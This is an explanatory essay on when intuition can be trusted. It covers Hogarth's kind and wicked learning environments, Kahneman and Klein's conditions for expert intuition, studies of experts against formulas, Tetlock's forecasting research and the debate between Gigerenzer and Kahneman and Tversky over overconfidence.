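# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments: When Intuition Can Be Trusted

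## What makes a learning environment kind or wicked

In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, so what a person learns matches the situation in which they later use it. In a wicked learning environment, feedback is missing or misleading, so what they learn differs systematically from that situation. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced both terms in *Educating Intuition* (2001), where he argued more broadly that people can train their intuition. People usually can't inspect a strong hunch directly, but they can test it indirectly by asking what experience produced it and whether that experience would have exposed a mistake.

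Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas that Hogarth originally used to illustrate wicked environments. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought the disease changed the appearance of the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers and then predicted who would develop typhoid. His predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients himself by going from mouth to mouth with unwashed hands.

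The physician correctly observed that the patients he expected to develop typhoid did develop it. But he had never made that prediction after only looking at a patient's tongue, without touching it. A few such cases would have shown him that his cue (an observable feature that people use to predict something they don't yet know) was worthless.

Psychologists call this an illusion of validity, meaning more confidence in a judgment than its record of accuracy justifies. Daniel Kahneman noticed it in himself while assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The physician is an unusual example because his forecasts were always right, but he had no such record to support his belief that tongues reveal typhoid.

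### How feedback trains intuition

Hogarth defines intuition as a judgment "reached with little apparent effort, and typically without conscious awareness" of how one got there. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) treats such judgments as the output of a tacit system, which works automatically, alongside a deliberate system, which takes effort and attention. The physician probably could not have said what made one tongue look worse than another, though he could say what he was looking at.

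On this account, most tacit responses are learned, and much of that learning is unintentional. Everything a person encounters first passes through a preconscious screen. Some of it enters memory without the person attending to it, which is why people can estimate fairly well how often they have done or seen things they never tried to count. The outcomes of a person's own actions pass through the same screen as new information. In Hogarth's example, you smile at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and you come away feeling that this person likes you. You remember the acquaintance's smile but not your part in producing it, even though you might have got no smile and felt less liked if you hadn't smiled first.

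The quality of an intuition depends on the feedback that shaped it. Automatic learning tends to produce roughly the right associations when feedback is prompt and accurate, but without feedback there is nothing to learn from. Hogarth points out that some feedback only increases confidence in a mistaken belief. This can happen without the learner doing anything, as when children have to be taught that the Earth is round because the ground looks flat.

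Hogarth's occupational examples follow the same division. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015), a blog post for teachers, quotes his contrast between a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether a forecast was right, and an emergency-room physician, who passes patients on and often never hears how they fared. In tasks like predicting loan failures, simple statistical models outperform people who have the same information, although the models don't predict very well either. Hogarth attributes this partly to people applying their own rules inconsistently and partly to feedback. A lender may wait a long time to learn how a loan turned out, and the decision to lend or refuse can itself affect the borrower's fortunes. Weather forecasters, who get accurate feedback, do well unaided in several kinds of forecasting. The comparison suggests that feedback matters, but it is weak evidence because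 lenders and forecasters differ in many other ways, including how predictable their subject is.

### Why the illusion lasts

In "Confidence in Judgment: Persistence of the Illusion of Validity" (1978), Hogarth and his frequent co-author Hillel Einhorn asked why experience so often fails to reduce false confidence. They looked at a common type of task, in which someone forms an overall judgment of a case, acts on it, and then uses the outcome to decide how good the judgment was. Hiring and lending are both tasks of this type.

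*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) restates the argument that acting on a judgment hides part of the evidence about it. An employer who turns away applicants who seem poor never finds out how they would have done. Other features of the task can make most of the outcomes the employer does see successes. These include the base rate (the share of all cases that would turn out well anyway), the selection ratio (the share that the judge accepts), and treatment effects (whatever acceptance itself does to the outcome). Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that generated outcomes from such variables and the true validity of the judgment. They found that, over a wide range of conditions, a person could become overconfident in a poor judgment and remain so.

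Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. A personnel manager has 1,000 applicants for 100 posts and selects by a test. Unknown to the manager the test is worthless, and scores have nothing to do with later performance. Half of all the applicants would succeed in the job, so about 50 of the 100 top scorers would succeed, just as if the manager had drawn names from a hat. But the firm gives its new staff good mentors, and mentoring lifts their success rate to 80%. The manager counts 80 successes and 20 failures, and credits the test. The true account is:

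observed success rate = base rate + effect of mentoring + contribution of the test = 50% + 30% + 0%

The manager sees only the total, which would have been the same with a base rate of 80% and no mentoring, or with a good test alone. Of the 900 rejected applicants, 450 would have succeeded without mentoring and 720 with it, but the manager never learns this because none of them worked at the firm. When a test is worthless, the selection ratio doesn't affect the success rate, but it does determine how much evidence is missing. Here the ratio is 10%, so the manager has no outcomes for nine out of every ten applicants.

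Memory adds to the problem. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist William Estes found that people coded outcomes as frequencies rather than probabilities. Einhorn and Hogarth note that turning a frequency into a probability requires attention to the times the event did not happen, which people tend to ignore. The manager remembers eighty good hires, but it takes additional work to ask out of how many, and compared with whom.

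The manager could find out whether the test works by hiring some low scorers and treating them exactly like everyone else, which includes giving them mentors. If the firm hired 50 low scorers without giving them mentors, about 25 would succeed, a rate of 50% against 80% for the high scorers, and the experiment would seem to prove that the test works. With mentors, about 40 of the 50 would succeed, the same rate as the high scorers.

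People may reasonably decline to run experiments of this sort because they have something to lose. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously, and who gives those customers better service. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions come true. He could test his judgment by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, he loses money by testing it. Einhorn and Hogarth are not sure that a waiter who understood this would choose to learn whether he was right. Einhorn used the term "outcome-irrelevant learning structures" for tasks in which, when people misunderstand how the task works, good outcomes do nothing to correct poor judgment or even make it worse.

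### The learning setting and the target setting

The 2001 definitions are based on feedback. In the 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues instead compare the learning setting (L), where a person acquires information, with the target setting (T), where the person applies it. Standard statistical inference assumes that both are random samples from a single population. Hogarth and colleagues think this assumption fits everyday judgment poorly, because the people one learned from may differ from the people one has to predict. Predictions also depend on the reference class, which is the group of cases a person thinks a judgment applies to. For a manager, it might be everyone who applies this year or only people similar to current employees, and the same past record can support different predictions for each group.

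They describe six ways L and T can relate, and illustrate each with the example of a manager selecting staff.

| Case | How L relates to T | The manager's situation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly, for past and present applicants alike | Kind |
| B | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
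| C | L is only a part of T | The firm never hired low scorers, so the manager has no data on their performance | Wicked |
| D | T is only a part of L | The local university has lowered its admission standards, top candidates no longer apply, and the manager does not realise it | Wicked |
| E | They overlap in part, for systematic reasons | New staff get excellent mentors, which inflates the performance that the manager learns from | Wicked |
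| F | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance | Wicked |

The example of the manager with the worthless test fits several rows. The test predicts performance no better than appearance does (F). The manager can't see this because the low scorers are missing (C) and mentoring has affected the results (E).

Case D shows how much the 2015 version differs from the original. The manager may have had accurate and plentiful feedback for years, but about a pool of applicants that no longer exists. On the 2001 wording alone, that would count as a kind learning environment. In the 2015 version, the answer also depends on where the person means to use the lesson. Hogarth and colleagues therefore regard changing environments as generally wicked, except when a learner can pick up the change from experience, as with the cycle of the seasons.

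Case B counts as kind even though the manager will often be wrong. Random error lowers some good workers' results and raises some poor workers' results, without favoring either direction. As the manager hires more people, their estimate of how scores relate to performance becomes more accurate, including their sense of how weak the relation is. When the mismatch is systematic, a larger sample may not help at all. If the firm in the illustration grew tenfold and hired 1,000 people from 10,000 applicants, the manager would count 800 successes instead of 80 and become more confident in the same mistaken view of the test.

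Several biases that psychologists had named separately have the same structure. Fund companies drop their worst-performing funds, so an investor who looks at the survivors overestimates past returns. A boss notices when an employee falls short of a task but seldom sees how much more the employee could have done after finishing it. The "hot stove" effect is the reverse of the hiring example, because unjustified distrust persists. Managers who abandon a new process after an early bad result never get the experience that might have changed their minds. These managers create the gap in their own experience, but other people can also cause a mismatch. An employer who asks someone to forecast beyond the range of past data puts that person in case C. Experimenters can create a mismatch by picking unrepresentative questions, a criticism Gerd Gigerenzer makes of much of the research on overconfidence.

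People seldom correct for mismatches between L and T, and by default they assume that the two match. Hogarth and colleagues suggest some reasons. Often a judgment only has to point in the right direction, so a rough match is enough. Assuming a match is also easy, whereas adjusting for a mismatch requires people to think about the limits of their own experience, which they may be unable to do. And people who know that cases are missing will still find it hard to correct for them, because it is unclear even in theory how to fill them in.

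### What a kind environment does not guarantee

If bad experience produces bad intuitions, better experience should produce better ones. Hogarth and Soyer tested this by giving participants probability problems that people typically get wrong and letting them watch simulated outcomes one after another instead of reasoning from a description. The participants' judgments were quite accurate, and they were confident in them. But the typhoid physician was confident in his judgments too, so confidence doesn't show whether a person learned in a kind or a wicked environment. The result supports the view that people can use good evidence when they get it, but it doesn't show that they can recognise bad evidence.

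A kind environment does not guarantee accurate judgment either. A person with good information may still combine it badly, for example by adding quantities that should be multiplied, or may give weight to something irrelevant that is fresh in mind. The two-settings framework covers only what information is available, not errors in how people use it. The authors think this division helps diagnose mistaken judgments, because if the environment was kind and a judgment is still wrong, the fault lies with the person.

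The penalties for error matter as well. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, ran five experiments in which people saw a number, W, chose a number, Q, and then received a score:

points = 500 − α(Q − D)²

D is the correct answer, which followed W closely but imperfectly, and α is "exactingness", or how severely the scoring punishes errors. Participants knew that they should maximise their points but did not know the formula. If α is zero, everybody scores 500 whatever they choose, so they can't learn from their scores. If α is 0.01, a choice that misses by 50 earns 475 points, which feels like success. If α is 0.5, the same choice earns minus 750. A participant who sees that score can't tell whether the choice was poor or the scoring harsh, just as a student with a low grade may not know whether the essay was weak or the teacher strict.

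Participants performed best when the scoring was moderately strict. The experimenters proposed that heavier penalties make good and bad choices easier to tell apart, but also drive people to abandon one strategy after another, including reasonable ones. Financial incentives improved performance when the scoring was lenient but not when it was strict. When the experimenters removed the harmful effect of strictness, performance rose as the scoring became stricter, which fits their explanation. All participants got a score after every trial based on how close they had come. Such feedback would usually be described as accurate and plentiful, yet some participants still learned poorly from it.

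Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. An animal that misses a predator may die, while one that flees from nothing loses a little time. Hogarth therefore expects intuition to be cautious about anything new and to see connections that aren't there. He expects experience to correct some of this, since people who act on a false belief usually get some feedback, whereas people who overlook a true connection get none. The hiring manager, who acted on a false belief and received eighty confirmations of it, is a reason to doubt how far this correction goes. Hogarth makes an exception for biased feedback, and he mentions bloodletting as a false belief that people kept acting on despite the harm it did.

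The 2015 paper claims that accurate intuition requires a kind environment, which is too strong if taken literally. The same paper says that kindness comes in degrees, and that a very noisy kind environment (case B) can leave people predicting worse than they would in some wicked ones (case C). For example, a manager who has hired only high scorers on an excellent test may judge low scorers correctly just by extending the trend downwards, and will then do better than a manager with complete records of a test that barely predicts anything. The physician also learned in a wicked environment, and his forecasts were never wrong. People can predict well after learning in a wicked environment as long as the pattern holds in the cases they never saw, or the hidden cause keeps operating, but they have no warning of when this will stop. If the physician had started washing his hands, his forecasts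 would have begun to fail, and he could not have worked out why from his experience.

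## Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert

The typhoid physician had no obvious reason to doubt himself, because every outcome he saw matched his predictions. Daniel Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, stayed confident in his judgments even though he regularly saw evidence that they were poor.

Kahneman (2011), in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, describes how he assessed candidates for officer training. Eight men who didn't know each other had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall, starting again if the log touched the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who lost his temper and who gave up, and graded each man as a leader. Their impressions were usually clear and their forecasts just as definite. Every few months they compared the forecasts with the opinions of the commanders at the officer school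 and found them only slightly better than blind guesses, but they still felt just as confident when they assessed the next group.

The comparison was a little unfair to the assessors. Only men they had passed went on to the school, so the weakest candidates were missing, which usually shrinks a correlation. The assessors may have been better at spotting hopeless cases than the results suggested. Still, they believed the results, and their confidence in judging the next man barely changed.

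Kahneman's explanation is that confidence is a feeling, which depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. A few scraps of evidence can make a very coherent story. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested a version of this by asking people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The two tests in one pair were highly correlated with each other, and the two in the other pair were not. Participants knew that all the tests predicted college performance equally well. They were more confident when they used the correlated pair, although the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of c with each other, the best combination of the two explains this much of the variation in grades:

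share explained = 2r² ÷ (1 + c)

Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with an outcome. Together they explain 32% of the variation in the outcome if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only about 18% if they have a correlation of 0.8, because the second test mostly repeats the first. People seem to take the repetition as confirmation.

The same paper describes a separate study of experienced officers on an Israeli selection board, who predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They knew from research that their assessments correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with later results. With a correlation of 0.3, sensible forecasts should stay close to the average, spreading only three-tenths as widely as the grades. The officers' forecasts spread about as widely as the real grades, which would make sense only if their assessments predicted grades perfectly.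 They did, however, predict too few failures.

Kahneman's case is a problem for any test that looks only at feedback. His feedback was late and incomplete, but it wasn't misleading. It failed to change his mind because it concerned the whole group, while his confidence came from the individual man he was assessing.

### What skill requires

The psychologist Gary Klein had started from the opposite experience, studying firefighting commanders who made good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein report that they spent several years looking for their disagreements and found fewer than they expected.

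Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than choosing between two as the researchers had supposed. A commander imagined carrying it out, went ahead if it seemed to work, adjusted it if it didn't, and turned to another plan only if he couldn't fix the first. The commanders had learned from more than a decade of real and imagined fires how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses. Other researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but when the researchers took them through particular incidents, they identified a range of cues, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

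Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that expert intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a stored pattern that supplies the answer. Recognition can be accurate only if the environment has high validity, meaning stable relations between identifiable cues and what happens next. People also need the chance to learn those relations through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman thinks anaesthetists have a better chance of developing good intuitions than radiologists because they get better and faster feedback.

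An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but gets better at finding favourable bets. Stock picking has low validity, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Kahneman once checked this using eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers at one firm. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to come out ahead each year. He correlated the advisers' results for every pair of years, and the 28 correlations averaged 0.01, which meant the firm had been paying bonuses for luck.

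The evidence that some experts have real skill is weaker than the evidence that others lack it. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and a history of success, whereas those in Kahneman's compare professionals with the best available formula. A fire commander could be the best in the city and still do worse than a formula would, if someone built one. Firefighters and stock pickers have therefore been judged by different standards, as Kahneman and Klein acknowledge.

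Kahneman and Klein also say that sufficiently talented people will eventually develop skill if the cues are valid and the feedback is good. Their example of baseball scouts makes this harder to accept, because the scouts had ample opportunity to learn yet often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to how a player looked. A defender could reply that the scouts' feedback must have been worse than it seemed, but the same reply could explain any failure to develop skill. Testing the claim therefore requires measuring the quality of feedback independently of whether skill appeared.

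### Regular environments and honest feedback

Kahneman and Klein's test differs from Hogarth's, though the two overlap enough to be easily confused. The difference is clear when one asks separately whether the environment is regular and whether the feedback is accurate.

| Task | Is the environment regular? | Is the feedback honest? | What experience tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Skill |
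| The typhoid ward | Yes | No | A false belief that keeps coming true |
| A fair lottery | No | Yes | At best, the knowledge that no number is luckier than another |
| Long-range political forecasting | Hardly, according to Kahneman and Klein | Late, sparse and ambiguous | Confidence without skill |

The typhoid physician meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions if they are taken literally. His patients reliably fell ill after he had picked them out, he had plenty of practice, and the outcome was unmistakable. Kahneman and Klein don't endorse him, since they cite Hogarth and treat wicked environments as places where the visible regularities mislead. But requiring "rapid and unequivocal" feedback doesn't exclude such places. Hogarth's test is stricter on this point, because feedback can be rapid and unequivocal and still come only from cases that the expert selected or outcomes that the expert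 caused.

Hogarth and colleagues are more lenient than Kahneman and Klein about very noisy tasks, because they still call a task kind if random error is its only problem. Kahneman and Klein would say that an employer whose test barely predicts performance can't develop skilled intuitions about applicants, because people have trouble detecting weak patterns and applying them consistently.

Both can be right, because Hogarth asks whether experience will mislead the employer, while Kahneman and Klein ask whether it will make the employer good at choosing. Neither side gives a figure for how much noise is too much. If the relation between test and performance weakens until it disappears, the test becomes a useless cue, and the kind environment becomes one that Hogarth classifies as wicked. The main thing people can learn from a very noisy environment is how weak their cues are, but the case of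 the Israeli assessors suggests we shouldn't expect them to learn it.

### Skill in one task and none in the next

Both conditions apply to tasks, but people usually have to decide whether to trust a person. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of many occupations. He found real expertise in some, including livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, and poor performance in others, including stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill in some tasks of a profession and none in others, and they think it is the rule. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than they predict hail.

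Kahneman and Klein reached the idea by thinking about different cases. Klein was thinking of experts who do their usual job in an unfamiliar situation, like firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. Kahneman was thinking of people who use their knowledge for a purpose it doesn't serve. For example, a financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well and then feel equally able to judge whether its shares are cheap, which depends on what other buyers have overlooked.

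Fractionation helps to explain how honest professionals become overconfident. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, and some of the confidence they gain from it is justified. But feedback on their long-term judgments about the same patient or conflict is slow and ambiguous. In Hogarth's terms, the short term is the learning setting and the long term is the target setting. Because the material is familiar in both, professionals have no cue that the setting has changed.

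The experts Klein studies seem better at noticing the limits of their expertise. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their field, perhaps because they face direct consequences for errors. A refusal to answer is therefore somewhat reassuring, but people who lack skill don't know when they lack it, so a confident answer may still come from one of them.

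### Experts against formulas

Researchers can test whether an environment contains usable cues by giving a formula the same cases that experts judge. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that made this comparison, most of them involving clinical psychologists. Simple statistical formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

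Kahneman and Klein also report a much larger review by Grove and colleagues (2000), which covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. A tie still favors the formula if it costs less, but building a formula requires a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions. The review also excluded outcomes such as the weather, which human forecasters predict well, so these counts don't show how experts perform in general.

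Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician he built a formula that imitated that clinician's own way of weighting the scales, and then tried both on new cases. The imitation was almost always more accurate than the original. It had no better theory of mental illness than the clinician did, but it gave the same answer whenever it got the same scores. If a clinician's lapses are random, the arithmetic is simple (each quantity is a correlation):

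accuracy of the clinician = accuracy of the clinician's rule × consistency in applying it

In a hypothetical example, a clinician whose rule has an accuracy of 0.40 and who applies it with a consistency of 0.75 will achieve an accuracy of only 0.30. Natalia Karelaia and Hogarth later found in a meta-analysis that consistency explains much of the gap in accuracy between people and formulas.

Kahneman and Klein therefore do not conclude that experts are inept. They write that no study in Meehl's tradition has found clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. Formulas predict better than experts where cues are weak, because statistical analysis can find a faint pattern and a formula applies it consistently. Predicting loan defaults is such a case, partly because so few borrowers default. Formulas can also do better in highly predictable environments, where people do worse only because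 their attention lapses.

A formula can beat chance only if the environment has some regularity. An environment can therefore be partly predictable even if its regularities are too weak to train anyone's intuition. This distinction matters for the boldest claim in the 2009 paper.

### Is long-range political forecasting impossible?

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting and scoring experts' forecasts of political and economic events. Highly educated specialists did no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast: "The task is simply impossible." They argue that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, though nobody could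 say how.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The tie between specialists and newspaper readers shows that specialist knowledge added nothing, which could happen if nobody can predict anything, but also if both groups can predict a little. Tetlock also tested simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and these did at least as well as the experts. The thought experiment makes a good case that nobody in 1880 could have forecast the Second World War, but a much weaker one that nobody can forecast whether a given border will move in the next ten years.

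Later tournaments have shown that some people can forecast world events with skill over short horizons. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a competition in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events mostly less than a year away. Tetlock helped to lead the winning team. He and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that forecasters' accuracy in one year had a correlation of about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. Kahneman ran the same kind of check on the wealth advisers and found a correlation of 0.01. The forecasters' result is evidence of skill, but not necessarily of intuition, because the best of them looked up how often similar events had happened and revised their probabilities as news came in.

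Forecasts become less accurate as the time horizon grows. In Tetlock's original study, experts did best at one year and approached chance at three to five. But he and his colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-changing matters up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Success on one topic is limited evidence, but it is enough to show that "impossible" is too strong a word for long-range forecasting.

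Kahneman and Klein's practical advice still holds. Someone who makes 25-year forecasts will live to see the results of only one or two rounds, too few to build an intuition from even if the subject were as regular as chess.

### Supplying better feedback by design

The tournaments gave forecasters clear questions, deadlines and scores, which politics doesn't normally provide. Hogarth and Emre Soyer went further in their experiments, using simulated outcomes to create the experience itself.

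The Monty Hall problem, one of the puzzles they used, shows why this might work. A prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a swap. Swapping wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference. The explanation is notoriously hard to accept, but someone who plays 60 simulated games and always swaps will win about 40, and can see that swapping wins more than half the time.

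Hogarth and Soyer (2010), in *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, describe two experiments. In one, people with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known problems with and without simulated experience, so the experimenters could compare answers both between people and within the same person. In the other, participants used the results of a regression analysis to make investment decisions. Even the statistically naive drew accurate conclusions after watching the simulations, and many preferred them to the usual presentation. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, call learning from simulations "kind experience" and contrast it with descriptions that people find hard to interpret.

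The result also affects how to interpret older evidence that intuition is poor. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018), in *Experience and description*, point out that research on biases has mostly used written problems that give people little chance to learn. Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1973 that their participants made few judgments and received no feedback. By contrast, Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, review experiments in which babies watch someone draw balls from a box. The babies tend to look longer when the sample doesn't match the box's contents, as if surprised. People may be better at learning frequencies from experience than from written descriptions.

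However, knowing how often something happens is not enough to forecast it well. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people who get feedback over many trials tend to predict each outcome about as often as it occurs. If a light comes on in 70% of trials, they predict it about 70% of the time. If they can't tell which trials are which, they are right on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They would be right on 70% if they predicted the light every time.

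A simulation also has to be written by someone who already knows how the process works. This is easy for the Monty Hall problem, with its three doors and a prize. To simulate the personnel manager's worthless test, the programmer would have to know how well the test works, and if the firm already knew that, the manager wouldn't need the simulation.

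## Gigerenzer's objection to the evidence on overconfidence

Hogarth and Soyer's simulations suggest that people judge well when they get good experience. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks even ordinary experience is often good enough, and that psychologists have underrated people's judgment by testing it on unusual questions. His best-known example is overconfidence.

In a typical experiment on overconfidence, people choose between two answers, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. They then say how sure they are, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. They are well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%. In most of these experiments, people are more confident than accurate. Researchers tried to reduce this overconfidence with rewards, warnings and clearer instructions, but had little success, and many concluded that it comes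 from a flaw in how people think.

### The argument

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, explain the same results without assuming such a fault. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People who can't recall an answer infer it from a cue, and their confidence is how often they believe the cue is right.
2. Experience makes this belief roughly correct.
3. People who write knowledge tests prefer tricky questions, on which good cues fail unusually often.
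4. People therefore look overconfident on these tests, although their confidence would suit a fair sample of questions.

Suppose a West German student in the late 1980s has to say whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger. If she remembers the populations, she answers with certainty. If not, she thinks of German cities in general and goes through the cues she knows, starting with the one she trusts most. She might first ask whether either city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top division. Neither does, so she tries other cues, such as whether one is a state capital or has a shorter licence plate code. The first cue that separates the two cities determines both her answer and her confidence. If no cue does, she guesses and says she is 50% confident.

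Among pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one city had a Bundesliga team, the city with the team was larger 91% of the time. This figure is the football cue's ecological validity, or how often the cue points to the right answer in the real environment. Cue validity is how often a person believes it does. A student who has learned the cue well will be 91% confident when she uses it, and she will be right in 91% of all such pairs.

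A quiz writer can make the student look overconfident through the choice of questions alone. The cue fails in about nine of every 100 pairs to which it applies. If the writer uses those nine pairs and nine of the others, the student will still be 91% confident but will get only half the questions right.

Gigerenzer and colleagues call the second premise "a bold assumption". They support it with evidence that people almost automatically register how often things occur, and they apply it to group averages, since individuals may learn odd lessons. They illustrate the third premise with the question of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone wrongly picks New York, which makes it a good quiz question, whereas nobody would bother to ask about Berlin and Rome. They knew of no earlier study of confidence in knowledge that had randomly sampled its questions from a defined reference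 class.

The demand for representative samples comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his method as sampling test material at random from the environment, or making material that preserves the environment's properties.

### The experiments

In Experiment 1, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered two sets of questions. For one set, the experimenters drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used all 300 possible pairs. The other set was 50 ordinary quiz questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Experiment 2 repeated the comparison with 97 new students and 210 city pairs.

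| Questions | Mean confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, quiz | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Experiment 1, city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Experiment 2, quiz | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Experiment 2, city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence disappeared on the city pairs in the first experiment and nearly disappeared in the second, where 60 of the 97 students were still somewhat overconfident. Warning half the students in the first experiment about overconfidence did not change their confidence.

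The experimenters tested whether people are simply better at judging their knowledge of cities. They picked 50 city pairs that were as difficult as the 50 quiz questions, and the students were similarly overconfident on these. This rules out the subject matter as the explanation. But the city pairs were both selected and difficult, because the experimenters picked ones that many students got wrong, so the check can't show whether selection or difficulty explains the overconfidence.

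The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. On the quiz in Experiment 1, they had been overconfident about individual answers, but they underestimated their score by only about one out of 50. On the city pairs, they underestimated it by about nine out of 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted both results. They argue that people judge a single answer by thinking about cities, but judge their total by thinking about how they usually do on quizzes, which are usually tricky.

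Sixty-seven students in Experiment 2 said that some of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were probably wrong. Most explained that they had been certain of each answer but knew that a few would be wrong and couldn't tell which. Kahneman had felt much the same about his officer candidates.

### Selection or difficulty?

Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that random sampling does not reliably remove overconfidence, and that the city pairs may have removed it only because they were easier than the quiz. Psychologists already knew that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Kahneman and Tversky also argued that the students estimated their totals accurately because a question about totals makes people consider how often they are right in general, which they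 neglect when they concentrate on the details of a single case.

*Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler, Tversky and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier study in which Dale Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which had the larger population. People were 75% confident and 68% accurate, and they were more overconfident on harder questions about the states. In a separate collection of about 25 randomly sampled question sets, people were overconfident on all five of the hardest sets and underconfident on all four of the easiest.

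Brenner and colleagues also reject Gigerenzer's argument that confidence in a single answer can't be wrong because probabilities describe only long series of events. Experimenters tell participants that 70% confidence should mean being right 70% of the time. A client whose lawyer is 99% sure of winning has good reason to be upset if the lawyer wins only 75% of such cases.

For the most useful comparison, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected results from 95 selected question sets and 35 representative ones. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds. Accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the representative ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1. The 1991 theory predicts this, since tricky questions should reduce accuracy without affecting confidence. They then compared only hard sets, on which people got 65%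 right for both kinds. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the representative ones. Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is the same, but representative sampling removed only half of the overconfidence. This second comparison included just 12 representative sets, from studies that differed in many other ways.

Some of the remaining 5 points may be a statistical artefact. People who are always 75% confident, and who would get 75% right in the long run, might by luck get 70% right on one set of questions and 80% on another. They would then look overconfident by 5 points on the first set, which would seem hard, and underconfident by 5 points on the second, which would seem easy. Juslin and colleagues corrected for this by measuring difficulty on one half of each data set and overconfidence on the other. They also allowed for careless use of the confidence scale,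 since someone who means 100% can only err by giving a lower number. After both corrections, they estimated that people would be overconfident by only about 3 points on representative questions so hard that they did no better than guessing. They warn that errors may add up when corrections are combined.

The hard-easy effect can't settle the dispute by itself. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed mathematically that all types of judges display it in almost all realistic cases. Even a perfectly sensible person can overestimate a poor performance, as Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), explain. Their model of someone who has just finished a quiz and doesn't yet know the score is:

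estimated score = w × score expected beforehand + (1 − w) × impression of how it went

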